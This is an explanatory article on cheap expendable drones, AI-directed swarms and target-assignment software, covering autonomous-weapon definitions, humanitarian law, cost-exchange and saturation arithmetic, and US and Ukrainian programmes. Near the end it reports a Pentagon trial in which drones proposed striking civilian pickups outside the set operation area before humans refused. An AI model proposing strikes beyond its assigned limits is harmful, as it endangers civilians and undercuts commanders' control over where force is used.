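# AI-directed drone swarms and low-cost expendable weapons: reliability and accountability

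## What cheap drones, swarms and AI tasking are

An AI-directed drone swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft whose software divides among them some of the work of finding and attacking targets. Most of these aircraft are cheap, and an army that can afford thousands of them needs the software because it soon runs short of people to fly them. Ukrainian officers and manufacturers gave a version of this reason to researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that they want machines in place of soldiers because Russia has far more soldiers to lose.

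Military buyers call a drone attritable if it is cheap enough that its owner expects to lose many and plans for those losses. An attritable reconnaissance drone may return and fly again, but a one-way attack drone is destroyed when its warhead explodes.

### What they cost

The cheapest drones are small quadcopters that a pilot steers through a video feed, known as first-person-view (FPV) drones. *David vs Goliath*, an article in a Georgetown University security review, puts the price of the attack version at about $400 to $1,000. The best-known long-range one-way attack drone is Iran's Shahed-136, which Russia also builds. CFR's *The New Era of Drone Warfare Takes Root in Iran* lists its range as up to 2,000 kilometres and its price as $20,000 to $50,000.

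That Shahed price is uncertain, though dozens of articles repeat it. Phenomenal World (2026) quotes a CSIS analysis to show how unscientific such estimates usually are. The analysis cites an Israeli missile expert who put the price of Russia's version as low as $20,000 to $30,000, and a British analyst who estimated closer to $80,000 after examining the parts of a captured drone.

A conventional cruise missile costs far more than a Shahed. Hoffmann (2026) reports in *High-Low Mix* that in August 2026 the US Navy gave the manufacturer Raytheon a $22.9 billion contract covering more than 7,000 Tomahawks. That averages about $3.3 million a missile, though some of the money pays for refurbishing old ones, so the average is not the exact price of a new Tomahawk. The same $3.3 million would buy between 65 and 165 Shaheds at the usual estimate. Hoffmann also describes a middle tier of low-cost missiles,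 priced at as little as a tenth of the high-end ones. To defend against drones, the US military sometimes fires missiles worth more than $1 million at a single Shahed, Fortune (2026) reported.

A drone's price is a poor guide to the cost of a hit, because many drones never reach their targets. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* estimated that Russia spends roughly $350,000 on Shahed-type drones for each target it strikes, about a third of the around $1 million it spends per target with its most cost-effective missile.

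### What counts as a swarm

News reports call almost any large group of drones a swarm, though many human pilots are often flying them. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. It was the first operation of its kind, and people steered the machines by remote control. An attack like that can grow only as fast as the supply of trained operators and working radio links.

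A salvo needs fewer people. Planners load a route and a set of coordinates into each drone, then launch them together. The drones may arrive within minutes of one another, but only because planners timed them to. If defenders shoot one down, the others continue as planned and its target is not hit.

In a true swarm, the drones share information and divide tasks among themselves. When one drops out, another can take over its target, and when two detect the same vehicle, only one needs to attack it. CSIS found that, as of early 2025, swarming in Ukraine was limited to small experiments, and no system in service could communicate, decide and adapt as a group. A product that its manufacturer calls a swarm may not coordinate in this way.

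The difference affects tactics and also how far a mistake spreads. A pilot who misreads a screen usually misdirects one drone. A wrong coordinate in a salvo plan misdirects every drone assigned to it. In a swarm, one drone can share a false identification that several others then act on.

### The steps of an attack

The strike is a small part of an attack. CNAS (2021), a Washington defence think tank, describes an engagement as a sequence of actions. It lists some that US forces began automating long before the current interest in AI, including tracking targets, prioritising them and timing the shot. Seven steps are enough to describe the sequence.

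| Step | What comes out of it | What software can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Find | A detection: something is at this place, at this time | Scan video, radar, sound or intercepted messages |
| Identify | A label, usually with a level of confidence | Compare the detection with learned examples or stored signatures |
| Rank | An ordered list of possible targets | Score the candidates (AI triage) |
| Assign | A particular drone matched to a particular target | Turn a commander's goal into tasks (AI tasking) |
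| Approve | Permission to attack, or a refusal | Present the case to a person, or apply conditions that people set earlier |
| Strike | An impact, a miss or an abort | Steer the last stretch (terminal guidance) |
| Assess | A judgement about what the drone hit | Compare images from before and after |

Armies divide the sequence differently. One common version is find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. In practice the steps also overlap, since a drone may keep identifying its target until it hits.

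The term "autonomous drone" is imprecise because software can take over any step and leave the others to people. With an FPV drone that has terminal guidance, a person finds a vehicle, decides it is an enemy vehicle and locks the drone onto it. Software then flies the final approach, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Ukrainian developers told CSIS that such systems recognise targets from about a kilometre away in combat, up from 300 metres, and from two kilometres in good conditions. In other cases, an intelligence platform finds and ranks targets for an officer, who then sends an ordinary piloted drone. Software has then done the first three steps, though the drone itself contains little or no AI.

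Israel's Harpy, a fielded one-way attack weapon that circles over an area looking for radar signals, divides the work between people and machine differently again. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), by the international lawyer Aurel Sari, describes how it works. People decide beforehand that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, store those radars' signatures and set how close a match has to be. After launch, the weapon compares any signal it detects with the stored signatures and dives on a match, so nobody needs to know a radar's location in advance. It breaks off if the radar goes silent.

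People have called all of these systems autonomous. Ukraine has no legal definition of the term, and its forces often use it for anything uncrewed, or for a drone that can navigate by itself. The US military defines autonomy more strictly, as the ability to reach a goal with little or no supervision in complex and unpredictable surroundings, and CSIS found nothing on the Ukrainian battlefield that met this definition. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) recommends naming the particular system and its job, because an objection to one system often doesn't hold for another. For example, the concern that officers will trust a ranked list too readily doesn't apply to a weapon that shows nobody a list.

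### Why definitions of autonomous weapons differ

People have argued for more than a decade over what counts as an autonomous weapon system. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, sort the answers into a broad "standard" view and a narrow "demanding" one. The US Department of Defense holds the standard view. Its 2023 definition covers a weapon that, once someone activates it, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", whether or not it uses AI. The definition includes the Harpy, systems that shoot down incoming missiles and, as Lundgren and Wood read it, even landmines. US policy does not prohibit such weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes.

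In 2017, Britain's defence ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". This demanding definition let it announce that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. The ministry has since softened the wording. The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard define an autonomous weapon as an artificial agent able to change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal. Lundgren and Wood object that no army could properly test a weapon that rewrites itself in the field, so the definition, they argue, would settle in advance that every autonomous weapon is illegal. That objection is fair to raise against any definition that requires learning in use, but it is less fair to Taddeo and Blanchard, who treat the ability to change the system's own rules as optional.

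The description of lethal autonomous weapon systems with the most diplomatic weight comes from a group of government experts meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty. On 4 September 2026, the group agreed to characterise such a system as a combination of weapons and technical components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported that the treaty's members agreed in November to open a path towards an international agreement.

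Much of the debate was over single words. The experts dropped "identify" from the definition in May 2025 and restored it that December. Between those dates, Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* recorded that several delegations were content with "select and engage" and a few insisted on including "identify". One worry was that each added verb would let a state nominally assign another task to a person and then argue that its weapon falls outside the definition.

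The word "capable" may prove more important for cheap drones. According to an unofficial transcript published by the United Nations, the group's chair said that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers built it for. The chair also said that the characterisation covers a weapon that is given only a category of target, such as tanks, and works out which objects to attack, but not one that attacks a particular enemy formation people have picked out. An FPV drone that can only follow a pilot's lock would therefore be outside the characterisation. The same drone with software that also lets it hunt for tanks unaided would seem to be inside, even when a pilot picks every target.

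The boundary of the weapon is also unclear. The experts' December 2025 draft, CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), referred to a "functionally integrated" combination, while the agreed text requires only that the parts operate together. The chair maintained that the meaning had not changed, but Sari doubts this in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Sari argues that in a network where any sensor may send data to any weapon, a sensor could count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it might contribute to an attack. States might then have to give it the legal review required for new weapons.

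AI triage raises the opposite problem. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, observed that the experts' draft would not cover AI systems that advise people on targets. Software that ranks hundreds of targets for an officer to approve one by one can therefore influence more deaths than a Harpy and still fall outside rules written for autonomous weapons. For that reason, Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, would focus more on how the operator and machine divide the work than on how a definition combines its verbs.

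### Two meanings of "reliable"

Mission failure is when a drone crashes, gets lost or misses its target. Mis-engagement is when it attacks something or someone it should not have, which can happen without any mechanical fault, as when a drone flies perfectly and hits a school bus. A mission can also fail without harming anyone, for example if the drone loses power over an empty field. Both can happen at once, as when jamming throws a drone off course and it comes down on a house.

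Published reliability figures mostly measure whether the mission succeeded. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the rate of successful strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, but these figures don't distinguish between failed drones that fell in fields and those that hit the wrong thing. Reliability in the legal literature tends to mean identifying the target correctly. The Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* begins with whether a weapon correctly verifies its intended target.

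Adjusting a weapon to reduce mis-engagements can increase mission failures, and vice versa. If its makers require a closer match before it attacks, it will strike fewer wrong objects but pass up more right ones. Low prices let a buyer make up for mission failures by launching more drones, since a $500 drone that works half the time costs $1,000 per success. But extra launches don't undo a mis-engagement, and each could cause another.

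### Three duties in attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, largely determines what a drone "should not have attacked". Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out the three IHL duties that matter most here. Türkiye, a major drone exporter, is among the states that have not joined the treaty.

**Distinction** means directing attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Fighters who are surrendering, or too badly wounded to fight, are also protected. An object's status can change by the hour: the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a time and then goes back to carrying passengers. (The ICRC is the International Committee of the Red Cross.)

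**Proportionality** forbids attacking even a lawful target if commanders expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The test is what they could expect beforehand, so a terrible outcome does not by itself prove a violation.

**Precautions in attack** means doing everything feasible to check that the target is military, choosing weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and calling the attack off if the target turns out to be protected.

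People disagree about how much these duties rule out. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that distinction limits when and where armies may use autonomous weapons but cannot support a blanket ban. The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because it finds it hard to picture realistic combat in which using them would not carry a significant risk of violations.

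The ICRC and Sari also disagree about when a person has to check the target. The ICRC says humans must make the legal judgements, which means making them before they activate the weapon, and it wants tight limits on area, duration and type of target to make this possible. Sari replies that the duty to verify concerns the particular object about to be struck. Someone can decide in advance that rocket launchers are lawful targets, but not that the shape a sensor will detect in forty minutes is a launcher rather than a civilian van. When a weapon picks its own targets, the machine makes that last check. If Sari is right, the machine's error rate bears directly on whether the people who launched it have met their legal duty.

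## How low cost and large numbers change the fighting

### The cost-exchange ratio

The cost-exchange ratio is what a defender spends to stop a weapon divided by what the attacker paid for it. A ratio of 10 means the defender spends $10 to destroy $1 worth of attacking weapons.

CSIS priced the Shahed at $35,000, halfway between the lowest estimate and the commonly quoted $50,000. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran’s Drone Campaign in the Gulf* puts a Patriot interceptor missile at around $4 million, about 114 times as much. Ukraine builds interceptor drones, small aircraft that hunt other drones, for $2,000 to $4,000 each. Several weapons cost more than these drones but less than a Patriot. The Coyote, an American interceptor, costs $125,000 a shot, according to Arab News' *What cost-effective options do Gulf states have to counter the drone menace?* Fighter jets can fire a Sidewinder missile or a guided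 rocket called APKWS. The prices below for both come from *Why Cheap Drones Destroy Expensive Things* in Missile Matters, an analyst's newsletter.

| Interceptor | Price per shot | Ratio against a $35,000 Shahed | Ratio against a $7,000 Shahed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | about $4 million | 114 | 571 |
| Sidewinder missile | $400,000–500,000 | 11–14 | 57–71 |
| Coyote | $125,000 | 3.6 | 18 |
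| APKWS rocket | $30,000 | 0.9 | 4.3 |
| Interceptor drone | $2,000–4,000 | 0.06–0.11 | 0.3–0.6 |

The $7,000 price comes from Phenomenal World's *Drones Like Bicycles* (2026), which disputes the usual figure. The United States builds LUCAS, its own version of the Shahed, for $35,000. *Drones Like Bicycles* argues that Iran, with its cheap labour, is unlikely to pay as much for a simpler machine. It compares two similar tractors, finds that the American one costs about five times as much to make, and divides the LUCAS price by five. A contact in Tehran gave an unverified figure of $4,000. The tractor comparison is rough, but it is reasonable to doubt the usual figure. If a Shahed costs $7,000, even an APKWS rocket costs more than the drone it is fired at.

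These ratios assume that every shot hits. When some miss, the average cost of a kill is the price of a shot divided by its chance of success. Ukrainian officials told CSIS that their interceptor drones succeed more than 60 percent of the time. At 60 percent, each kill costs roughly $3,300 to $6,700. Jets also cost money to fly, up to $30,000 an hour for an F-15E.

An interceptor can be worth firing even when it costs far more than its target. CSIS's *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts* gives the example of US Navy ships in the Red Sea, which fired $2 million missiles at Houthi drones that reportedly cost $2,000. The ships were protecting a route that carried about a tenth of the world's seaborne trade, and cheaper weapons had a shorter range. When the destroyer USS Gravely used its gun instead, the incoming missile came within a mile of the $2 billion ship. Peter Mitchell,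 a US Army air defence officer writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues more generally that an interceptor's cost should be compared with the loss it prevents. If a drone has a one-in-five chance of destroying a $100 million radar, the expected loss is $20 million, so a $4 million missile is worth firing.

That reasoning works less well over a month of firing than for a single shot, because the defender may need each missile later. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran answered with drones and missiles across the Gulf. War on the Rocks reports that the defenders used over 1,000 Patriot interceptors in ten days, from regional stocks of perhaps 1,800 to 2,300. RUSI's *Over 11,000 munitions in 16 Days of the Iran War*, a guest commentary based on its own ledger, estimates that in 16 days the coalition spent at least $19 billion on missile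 interceptors and about $25 million on half a million rounds fired from guns. After a ceasefire and renewed fighting, Park's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* put American Patriot stocks at under 1,000.

Missile Matters argues that the cost problem was "largely moot" for the drones that jets intercepted in the Gulf, because most of the jets seemed to be firing APKWS rockets. Some drones got past the jets, though, and the Gulf states had few cheap weapons near the targets to stop them.

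### How an attacker saturates a defence

Running out of shots matters more than overspending on them. For example, a defender with 20 interceptors, each with an 80 percent chance of destroying a drone, would stop 16 drones on average if it had time to fire them all. An average of four drones would get through if the attacker sent 20, and 34 would get through if it sent 50.

The defence performed equally well both times, but the larger attack cost less for each drone that arrived. Twenty Shaheds at $35,000 each cost $700,000, or $175,000 per arrival. Fifty cost $1.75 million, or about $51,000 per arrival. Once the defender has no shots left, every additional drone gets through, so each extra arrival costs the attacker only the $35,000 purchase price.

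Decoys help more armed drones get through. A Ukrainian air force spokesman told The Kyiv Independent that almost half of Russia's drones may be decoys, which cost in the low thousands of dollars. If an attacker sends 25 armed drones, the same 20 interceptors stop 16 and nine get through. If the attacker adds 25 decoys that the defender can't tell apart from the armed drones, at perhaps $3,000 each, half the successful shots hit decoys and 17 armed drones get through. The attacker has spent $75,000 on decoys to get eight more armed drones past the defender.

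The defender can also use large numbers of low-cost weapons. Suppose 60 interceptor drones that work 60 percent of the time replace the 20 missiles. Against 50 attackers, one attempt at each stops 30, and the remaining ten interceptors stop about six more, so 14 get through instead of 34. At $4,000 apiece, the 60 interceptors cost $240,000, compared with $80 million for 20 Patriots. This calculation assumes that there are crews to launch all the interceptors and that the interceptors are in the right place, which is a large assumption given their short range.

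Iran opened its campaign with large numbers of drones and missiles. CSIS counted 867 drones and 339 missiles on 1 March 2026, then between 190 and 392 weapons a day for the rest of the week. The United Arab Emirates alone detected 1,422 drones in eight days. Crowded skies also confuse defenders. Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E jets after mistaking them for hostile aircraft.

Russia built up its drone attacks more slowly and sustained them. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* reports that Russia launched about 200 Shaheds a week in September 2024 and more than 1,000 a week by March 2025, and that it often lost more than 75 percent of them. Even the lost drones helped Russia, because each one occupied a gun crew or a jammer, or used up a missile.

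### Why a drone that usually fails can be a good buy

CSIS calculated its figure of $350,000 per target struck by dividing the Shahed's price by a hit rate of one in ten. The Kh-22 missile in the same comparison hit its target about 95 percent of the time but cost around $1 million per hit, so the Shahed was cheaper per target struck despite its much lower hit rate.

CSIS based that calculation on launches up to the end of 2024, and the drones have since improved. Two later CSIS reports give higher hit rates. *The New Salvo War* reports that the rate nearly doubled to 20 percent, and *Russia’s Intense Air Campaign in October* found a similar rate in October 2025. If the price per drone stayed the same, each hit cost $175,000 at the 20 percent rate. These figures are imprecise because the data count decoys as failed Shaheds.

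The advantage depends on the target. CSIS puts the Shahed's payload at about 50 kilograms and the Kh-22's at about 1,000. At a 10 percent hit rate, Russia pays around $7,000 for each kilogram that a Shahed delivers, and about $1,000 for each kilogram from a Kh-22. Fifty kilograms is enough for a transformer or a fuel tank, but the missile may be the cheaper way to destroy a bridge or a bunker.

This calculation does not include attacks on the wrong target. Suppose one drone costs $500 and hits its intended target 25 percent of the time, while another costs $5,000 and hits 80 percent of the time. Each attacks the wrong target in one launch out of a hundred. To get 100 hits on intended targets, the buyer needs 400 of the cheap drones, for $200,000, or 125 of the expensive ones, for $625,000. The cheap drones save $425,000 but attack the wrong target about four times, compared with once or twice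 for the expensive ones.

In general, the number of wrongful strikes per good hit is the chance of a wrongful strike divided by the chance of a good hit. A lower price saves the buyer money but doesn't change this ratio, so the people under the extra drones face more wrongful strikes.

However, a drone that often fails may also have fewer chances to strike the wrong thing, since one shot down over a field can't go on to attack a school bus. If the cheap drone's rate of wrongful strikes fell in proportion to its rate of good hits, the two fleets would do equal harm. So it matters why the drones fail. Losses to gunfire on the way in may add little danger apart from falling wreckage. Bad navigation and poor target recognition are more dangerous because they not only waste drones but also send them to the wrong place.

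### Why large numbers push armies towards autonomy

Jamming makes it hard for a pilot to finish an attack. An ordinary FPV drone receives commands and sends back video by radio, and a jammer masks both signals with noise. Radio signals weaken roughly with the square of distance, so a drone 10 kilometres from its pilot and one kilometre from an equally powerful jammer receives the jammer's signal about 100 times more strongly than the pilot's. The link is therefore most likely to fail near the target, where the pilot needs it most, but terminal guidance lets the drone finish the attack without it.

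Satellite navigation has the same weakness. Ukraine steers some Shaheds off course by transmitting false positioning signals, and Russia has responded with a jam-resistant receiver called Kometa-M, which analysts also found in debris in the Emirates. Interceptors also depend on communication links. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) reported that disruptions to the satellite internet service were threatening Ukraine's progress against jet-powered drones.

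Jamming is a strong reason to let software fly the last kilometre, but a weaker reason to let it choose the target, because a person can do that before the link fails. Both sides in Ukraine also use another remedy, drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which radio jammers can't disrupt.

**A shortage of operators** limits how many drones an army can use at once. On one night in December 2025, Russia sent nearly 500 drones at Ukraine. If 60 percent of interceptor drone flights succeeded, stopping them all would take about 830 flights. At four flights per crew, Ukraine would need more than 200 crews that night, all within reach of the right targets. CSIS counts trained operators in dedicated units among the main reasons Ukraine's drone defence works, and training an operator takes longer than building a $3,000 drone.

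Software can reduce the need for pilots by letting one person supervise several drones. This puts the most strain on the step of assigning tasks to the drones. Crews still have to move, arm and launch them, so the reduction in staff is smaller than one would expect from the ratio of drones to supervisors.

Speed leaves people little time to decide. A Shahed flies at about 185 kilometres an hour, or three kilometres a minute. If a radar picks up 50 of them together at 30 kilometres, they will arrive in about ten minutes. An officer who takes 30 seconds over each one can decide on only 20 of the 50 in that time. Jet-powered drones fly faster, so they leave time for fewer decisions.

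This argument is strongest in defence, where waiting means being hit. Attackers usually have more time. A fuel depot will still be there in an hour, but a mobile rocket launcher may not be, so armies that hunt moving targets do have reason to hurry. Still, the case for automatic air defence applies only partly to automatic attacks on ground targets.

A few officers could not approve thousands of strikes one at a time within minutes. *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026), an opinion piece in Defense One, overstates this problem when it calls human oversight of thousands of autonomous systems at once "a mathematical impossibility". An army could hire more officers, launch fewer drones or have people approve groups of targets beforehand. But each option gives up some of the speed or savings that made the drones attractive, so commanders may not choose it.

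### Production and use in Ukraine, Russia, China and Iran

According to CSIS's *The Geography of Coercion*, Russia was launching more than 5,000 long-range drones a month in early 2026, which is a rate of over 60,000 a year. Phenomenal World cites an estimate of 18,540 to 24,460 drones a year for Russia's best-known drone factory, at Alabuga. Other plants and large numbers of decoys probably explain much of the gap, though the two figures may also cover different periods.

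Ukraine has put much of its effort into interceptors. Its officials told CSIS that the country made over 100,000 in 2025 and was delivering nearly 950 a day by December. In autumn 2026, the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* reported that interceptors and other defences were still stopping thousands of Shaheds.

Russia responded by making its drones faster. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes 2026 as a contest between Russia's jet-powered drones and Ukraine's interceptors. In the last week of November, Ukraine shot down 77 percent of the jets and neutralised 91 percent of other drones, according to official figures reported in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026). The same article counts 255 jets and about 70 other drones that got through. These numbers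 imply that Russia launched some 1,100 jets and 800 slower drones that week, so the jets, which are harder to shoot down, had become more common than the slower drones. By 6 December Ukraine was shooting down 80 percent of the jets, but its commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, called the remaining 20 percent "a bloody awful situation", according to *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026).

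China supplies both sides of the war in Ukraine. *The Pentagon's 'Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* (Robertson, 2025) describes how Ukrainian soldiers early in the war mostly bought drones from DJI, a Chinese company with about 90 percent of the consumer market, and adapted them for combat. Russia builds Shaheds with Chinese components. China also dominates the supply of materials that defenders need. It produces over 80 percent of the world's tungsten, according to RUSI, and the guns that shoot down drones cheaply in the Gulf fire tungsten ammunition.

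Drones made up about 71 percent of the attacks that CSIS recorded in the first week of Iran's campaign. The United States also used cheap drones, sending LUCAS into combat for the first time, according to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*. DefenseScoop's *Air Force moves to accelerate effort to replace MQ-9 Reaper* (2026) reports that the air force lost dozens of its larger MQ-9 Reaper drones and now wants a cheaper successor that it can buy in quantity.

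### The American build-up

The Pentagon's first big attempt to field affordable drones in large numbers was Replicator, which Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced in August 2023. She pledged to field thousands within two years. Her main concern was China, which could outbuild the United States in most areas.

Replicator fell short of its goal, and troops had received hundreds of systems by the deadline, current and former officials told DefenseScoop (2025). The Wall Street Journal reported several reasons, according to a summary by Responsible Statecraft. Some of the chosen drones were unreliable, others cost too much to buy in bulk, and a few existed only as concepts when the Pentagon picked them. Officials also struggled to buy software that could command large numbers of different drones together. Without that software, even a large number of drones cannot operate as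 one force. In late 2025 the Pentagon moved the whole portfolio to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command (The Washington Times, 2025).

The Drone Dominance Program is a separate, narrower effort to buy small one-way attack drones, with a budget of $1.1 billion over two years. It picks suppliers through four rounds of competitive trials called Gauntlets. According to the War Department's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*, orders should grow from 30,000 drones a round to 150,000, while the target price falls from $5,000 to about $3,000 per drone. The department intends to field more than 200,000 drones by 2027.

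At $3,000 to $5,000 each, 200,000 drones would cost between $600 million and $1 billion. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon ordered 30,000 drones after the programme's first round and planned to buy about 60,000 more after the second. Officials describe the second batch as cheaper and more capable. But even $3,000 is at least three times the price of a Ukrainian attack FPV drone. The programme's preference for American suppliers accounts for some of the difference, as do any features that the Ukrainian drones lack.

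The 2027 budget contains much larger sums, which are easy to count twice. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, describes a $53.6 billion request that also carries the Drone Dominance name. Only $16.9 billion would buy uncrewed systems. The rest would pay for defences against them ($14.4 billion), moving supplies under attack ($13.5 billion), software and systems that let machines work together ($4.5 billion), and institutions and staff ($4.3 billion).

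Defense One gives a different total, $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had about $226 million the year before. It says $1 billion of this is in the ordinary budget and the rest is in reconciliation, a special procedure for passing spending bills through Congress. Without that $1 billion, the total is $53.6 billion, so the two reports probably describe mostly the same money.

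In October 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he wanted roughly $50 billion in reconciliation funding to build millions of autonomous systems. Oliverio calls this separate from the original $53.6 billion request, but notes that the budget documents leave unclear how the two relate. If Defense One is right about where the original request falls in the budget, Hegseth may have been asking again for much of the same money. The two figures therefore cannot safely be added to give a total of over $100 billion, and both are requests that Congress can refuse.

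On 30 September 2026 Hegseth also announced a new headquarters, Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to combine the buying of drones with their use in operations. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it needs legislation and that the armed services are creating career paths for robotics specialists. For now, a planning team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that an internal memo of 30 November gives the team until 7 January 2027 to nominate a commander and until 1 October to have the command partly working. The mission statement includes "winning the cost exchange".

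### Have cheap drones transformed war?

Hegseth speaks of an "autonomous and robotic revolution" that upsets decades-old assumptions about war. Boot argues in *The Iran War's Hard Lessons* that Washington should buy fewer expensive crewed aircraft and ships and far more cheap drones. Plenty of evidence supports them. Iran, on a limited budget, damaged American radars in the Gulf and made its opponents use up missiles that will take years to replace. *Drone Primer* (2026), published by the Vandenberg Coalition, an advocacy group, credits Ukrainian drones with damaging so much of Russia's oil refining that Moscow had to import fuel from Belarus.

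The effect on the outcome of wars is harder to find. In Ukraine, CSIS counted 358 reports of damage from Russian missiles and drones in 2023 and 1,553 in 2025. Yet the front line has moved little since the first year of the war, and Ukraine has remained politically united. In the Gulf, Park judges that Iranian attacks caused casualties and extensive damage to bases but did not reduce American and allied operations.

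A static front line is ambiguous evidence of how much drones have changed the fighting. CSIS describes a widening zone near the front where drones, artillery and glide bombs make any movement dangerous. Drones may be part of the reason neither army can advance, which would be a large change in warfare.

Older weapons also remain important. Artillery and glide bombs are used heavily close to the front. Farther back, expensive missiles are still very hard to stop. Ukraine intercepted only 8 percent of Russian ballistic missiles between September and November 2026, according to NV's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026). Mitchell's warning applies here, because a country that rebuilt its defences around cheap drones alone would have nothing to fire at these missiles.

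RUSI sees the old problem of factories and supply in the Iran war. It affects even gun ammunition, the cheap option, which needs explosives and propellant from the same few American plants that supply the missile makers. Drones with explosive warheads need explosives too, so they face the same supply problem despite their low price.

The Pentagon named Project Agincourt after the battle of 1415, in which English archers with cheap longbows beat armoured French knights. Vincent points out that France went on to win the war. Hegseth's own account of Ukraine is more careful. He says that the lesson is to adapt quickly and that no single type of drone wins wars. Events of the past two years support this view, as Shahed hit rates doubled, Ukraine produced interceptors by the hundred thousand, and Russia switched to jet-powered drones. Drones that an army buys in bulk one year may not get past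 the next year's defences. That is a good reason to buy them in six-month rounds, as the Drone Dominance Program does, and to be wary of stockpiling millions.

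## How software assigns targets and tasks to drones

The software that Replicator's officials struggled to buy has to turn one commander's goal into separate instructions for many drones. For example, a commander might want to stop enemy vehicles from using a road overnight, with a few reconnaissance drones, a dozen attack drones and too few pilots to fly them all. Before launch, the commander and staff choose the stretch of road, the hours and the kinds of vehicle that count as targets, and the software then works within those limits.

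### Triage: finding and ranking the vehicles

Drone video, radar, microphones and intercepted messages all produce reports of vehicles, and several reports may concern the same vehicle. Software compares the times and locations of the reports, allows for each sensor's error, and merges those that probably match. If it wrongly merges reports of two different vehicles, one of them disappears from the commander's map. If it counts one vehicle twice, it adds a target that doesn't exist, and a drone may later search for it.

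A recognition model then searches the images and gives each object it finds a position, a label such as "truck" and a confidence score. People have decided beforehand how high the score must be for an object to stay on the list.

Ranking also depends on numbers that people chose earlier. A simple method multiplies a target's value by the confidence score. Suppose the staff rate a rocket launcher at 10 and a supply truck at 3. A possible launcher with a confidence of 0.5 scores 5, while an almost certain truck at 0.95 scores 2.85. The launcher ranks first even though, if the confidence score is accurate, there is a 50% chance that it is something else. Real systems can also account for the age of a sighting or the distance to the nearest drone. But any ranking that gives weight to value will put some doubtful identifications near the top, and an officer most needs to check those.

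Ukraine already uses software for much of this work. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes Delta, a shared digital map that combines information from drones, satellites, fixed cameras, sensors and scouts. A linked application called Vezha analyses drone video, using an AI system called Avengers to identify possible targets, and another module passes those targets to strike units. CSIS also describes Zvook, which listens for targets, and Griselda, which extracts intelligence from group chats and intercepted Russian messages. It says AI replaces 99 percent of human labour in analysing sound and text, a figure that does not cover decisions about what to attack.

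In June 2026 the Pentagon tested whether drones could tell military vehicles from civilian ones, as part of a series of swarm trials called Swarm Forge. Some of the drones proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickups parked outside the area set for the operation, according to InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of a Bloomberg article. Human commanders refused. A defence official thought the drones were relying on earlier training with white Toyota Hiluxes in the desert. That might explain why they mislabelled the pickups, but not why they proposed targets outside the operation area. Software can check a truck's coordinates against a boundary without AI, and unless the drones had also misjudged where the trucks were, that check should have removed them before a commander saw the proposals.

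### Turning an order into a plan

In the invented mission, the commander now has a list of vehicles and must tell the drones what to do about them. The Pentagon wants troops to do this in ordinary English. On 13 January 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, opened a $100 million prize challenge for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator". The Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group are partners in the challenge. DIU (2026) describes the orchestrator as technology that translates a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions that machines can carry out.

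Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can translate a sentence into a structured plan that sets out which vehicles should act, what they should do, where, and under what conditions. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) quotes sample orders from the official guidance. One leaves little to interpret, telling craft 1 to 5 to move into "echelon left", a diagonal formation.

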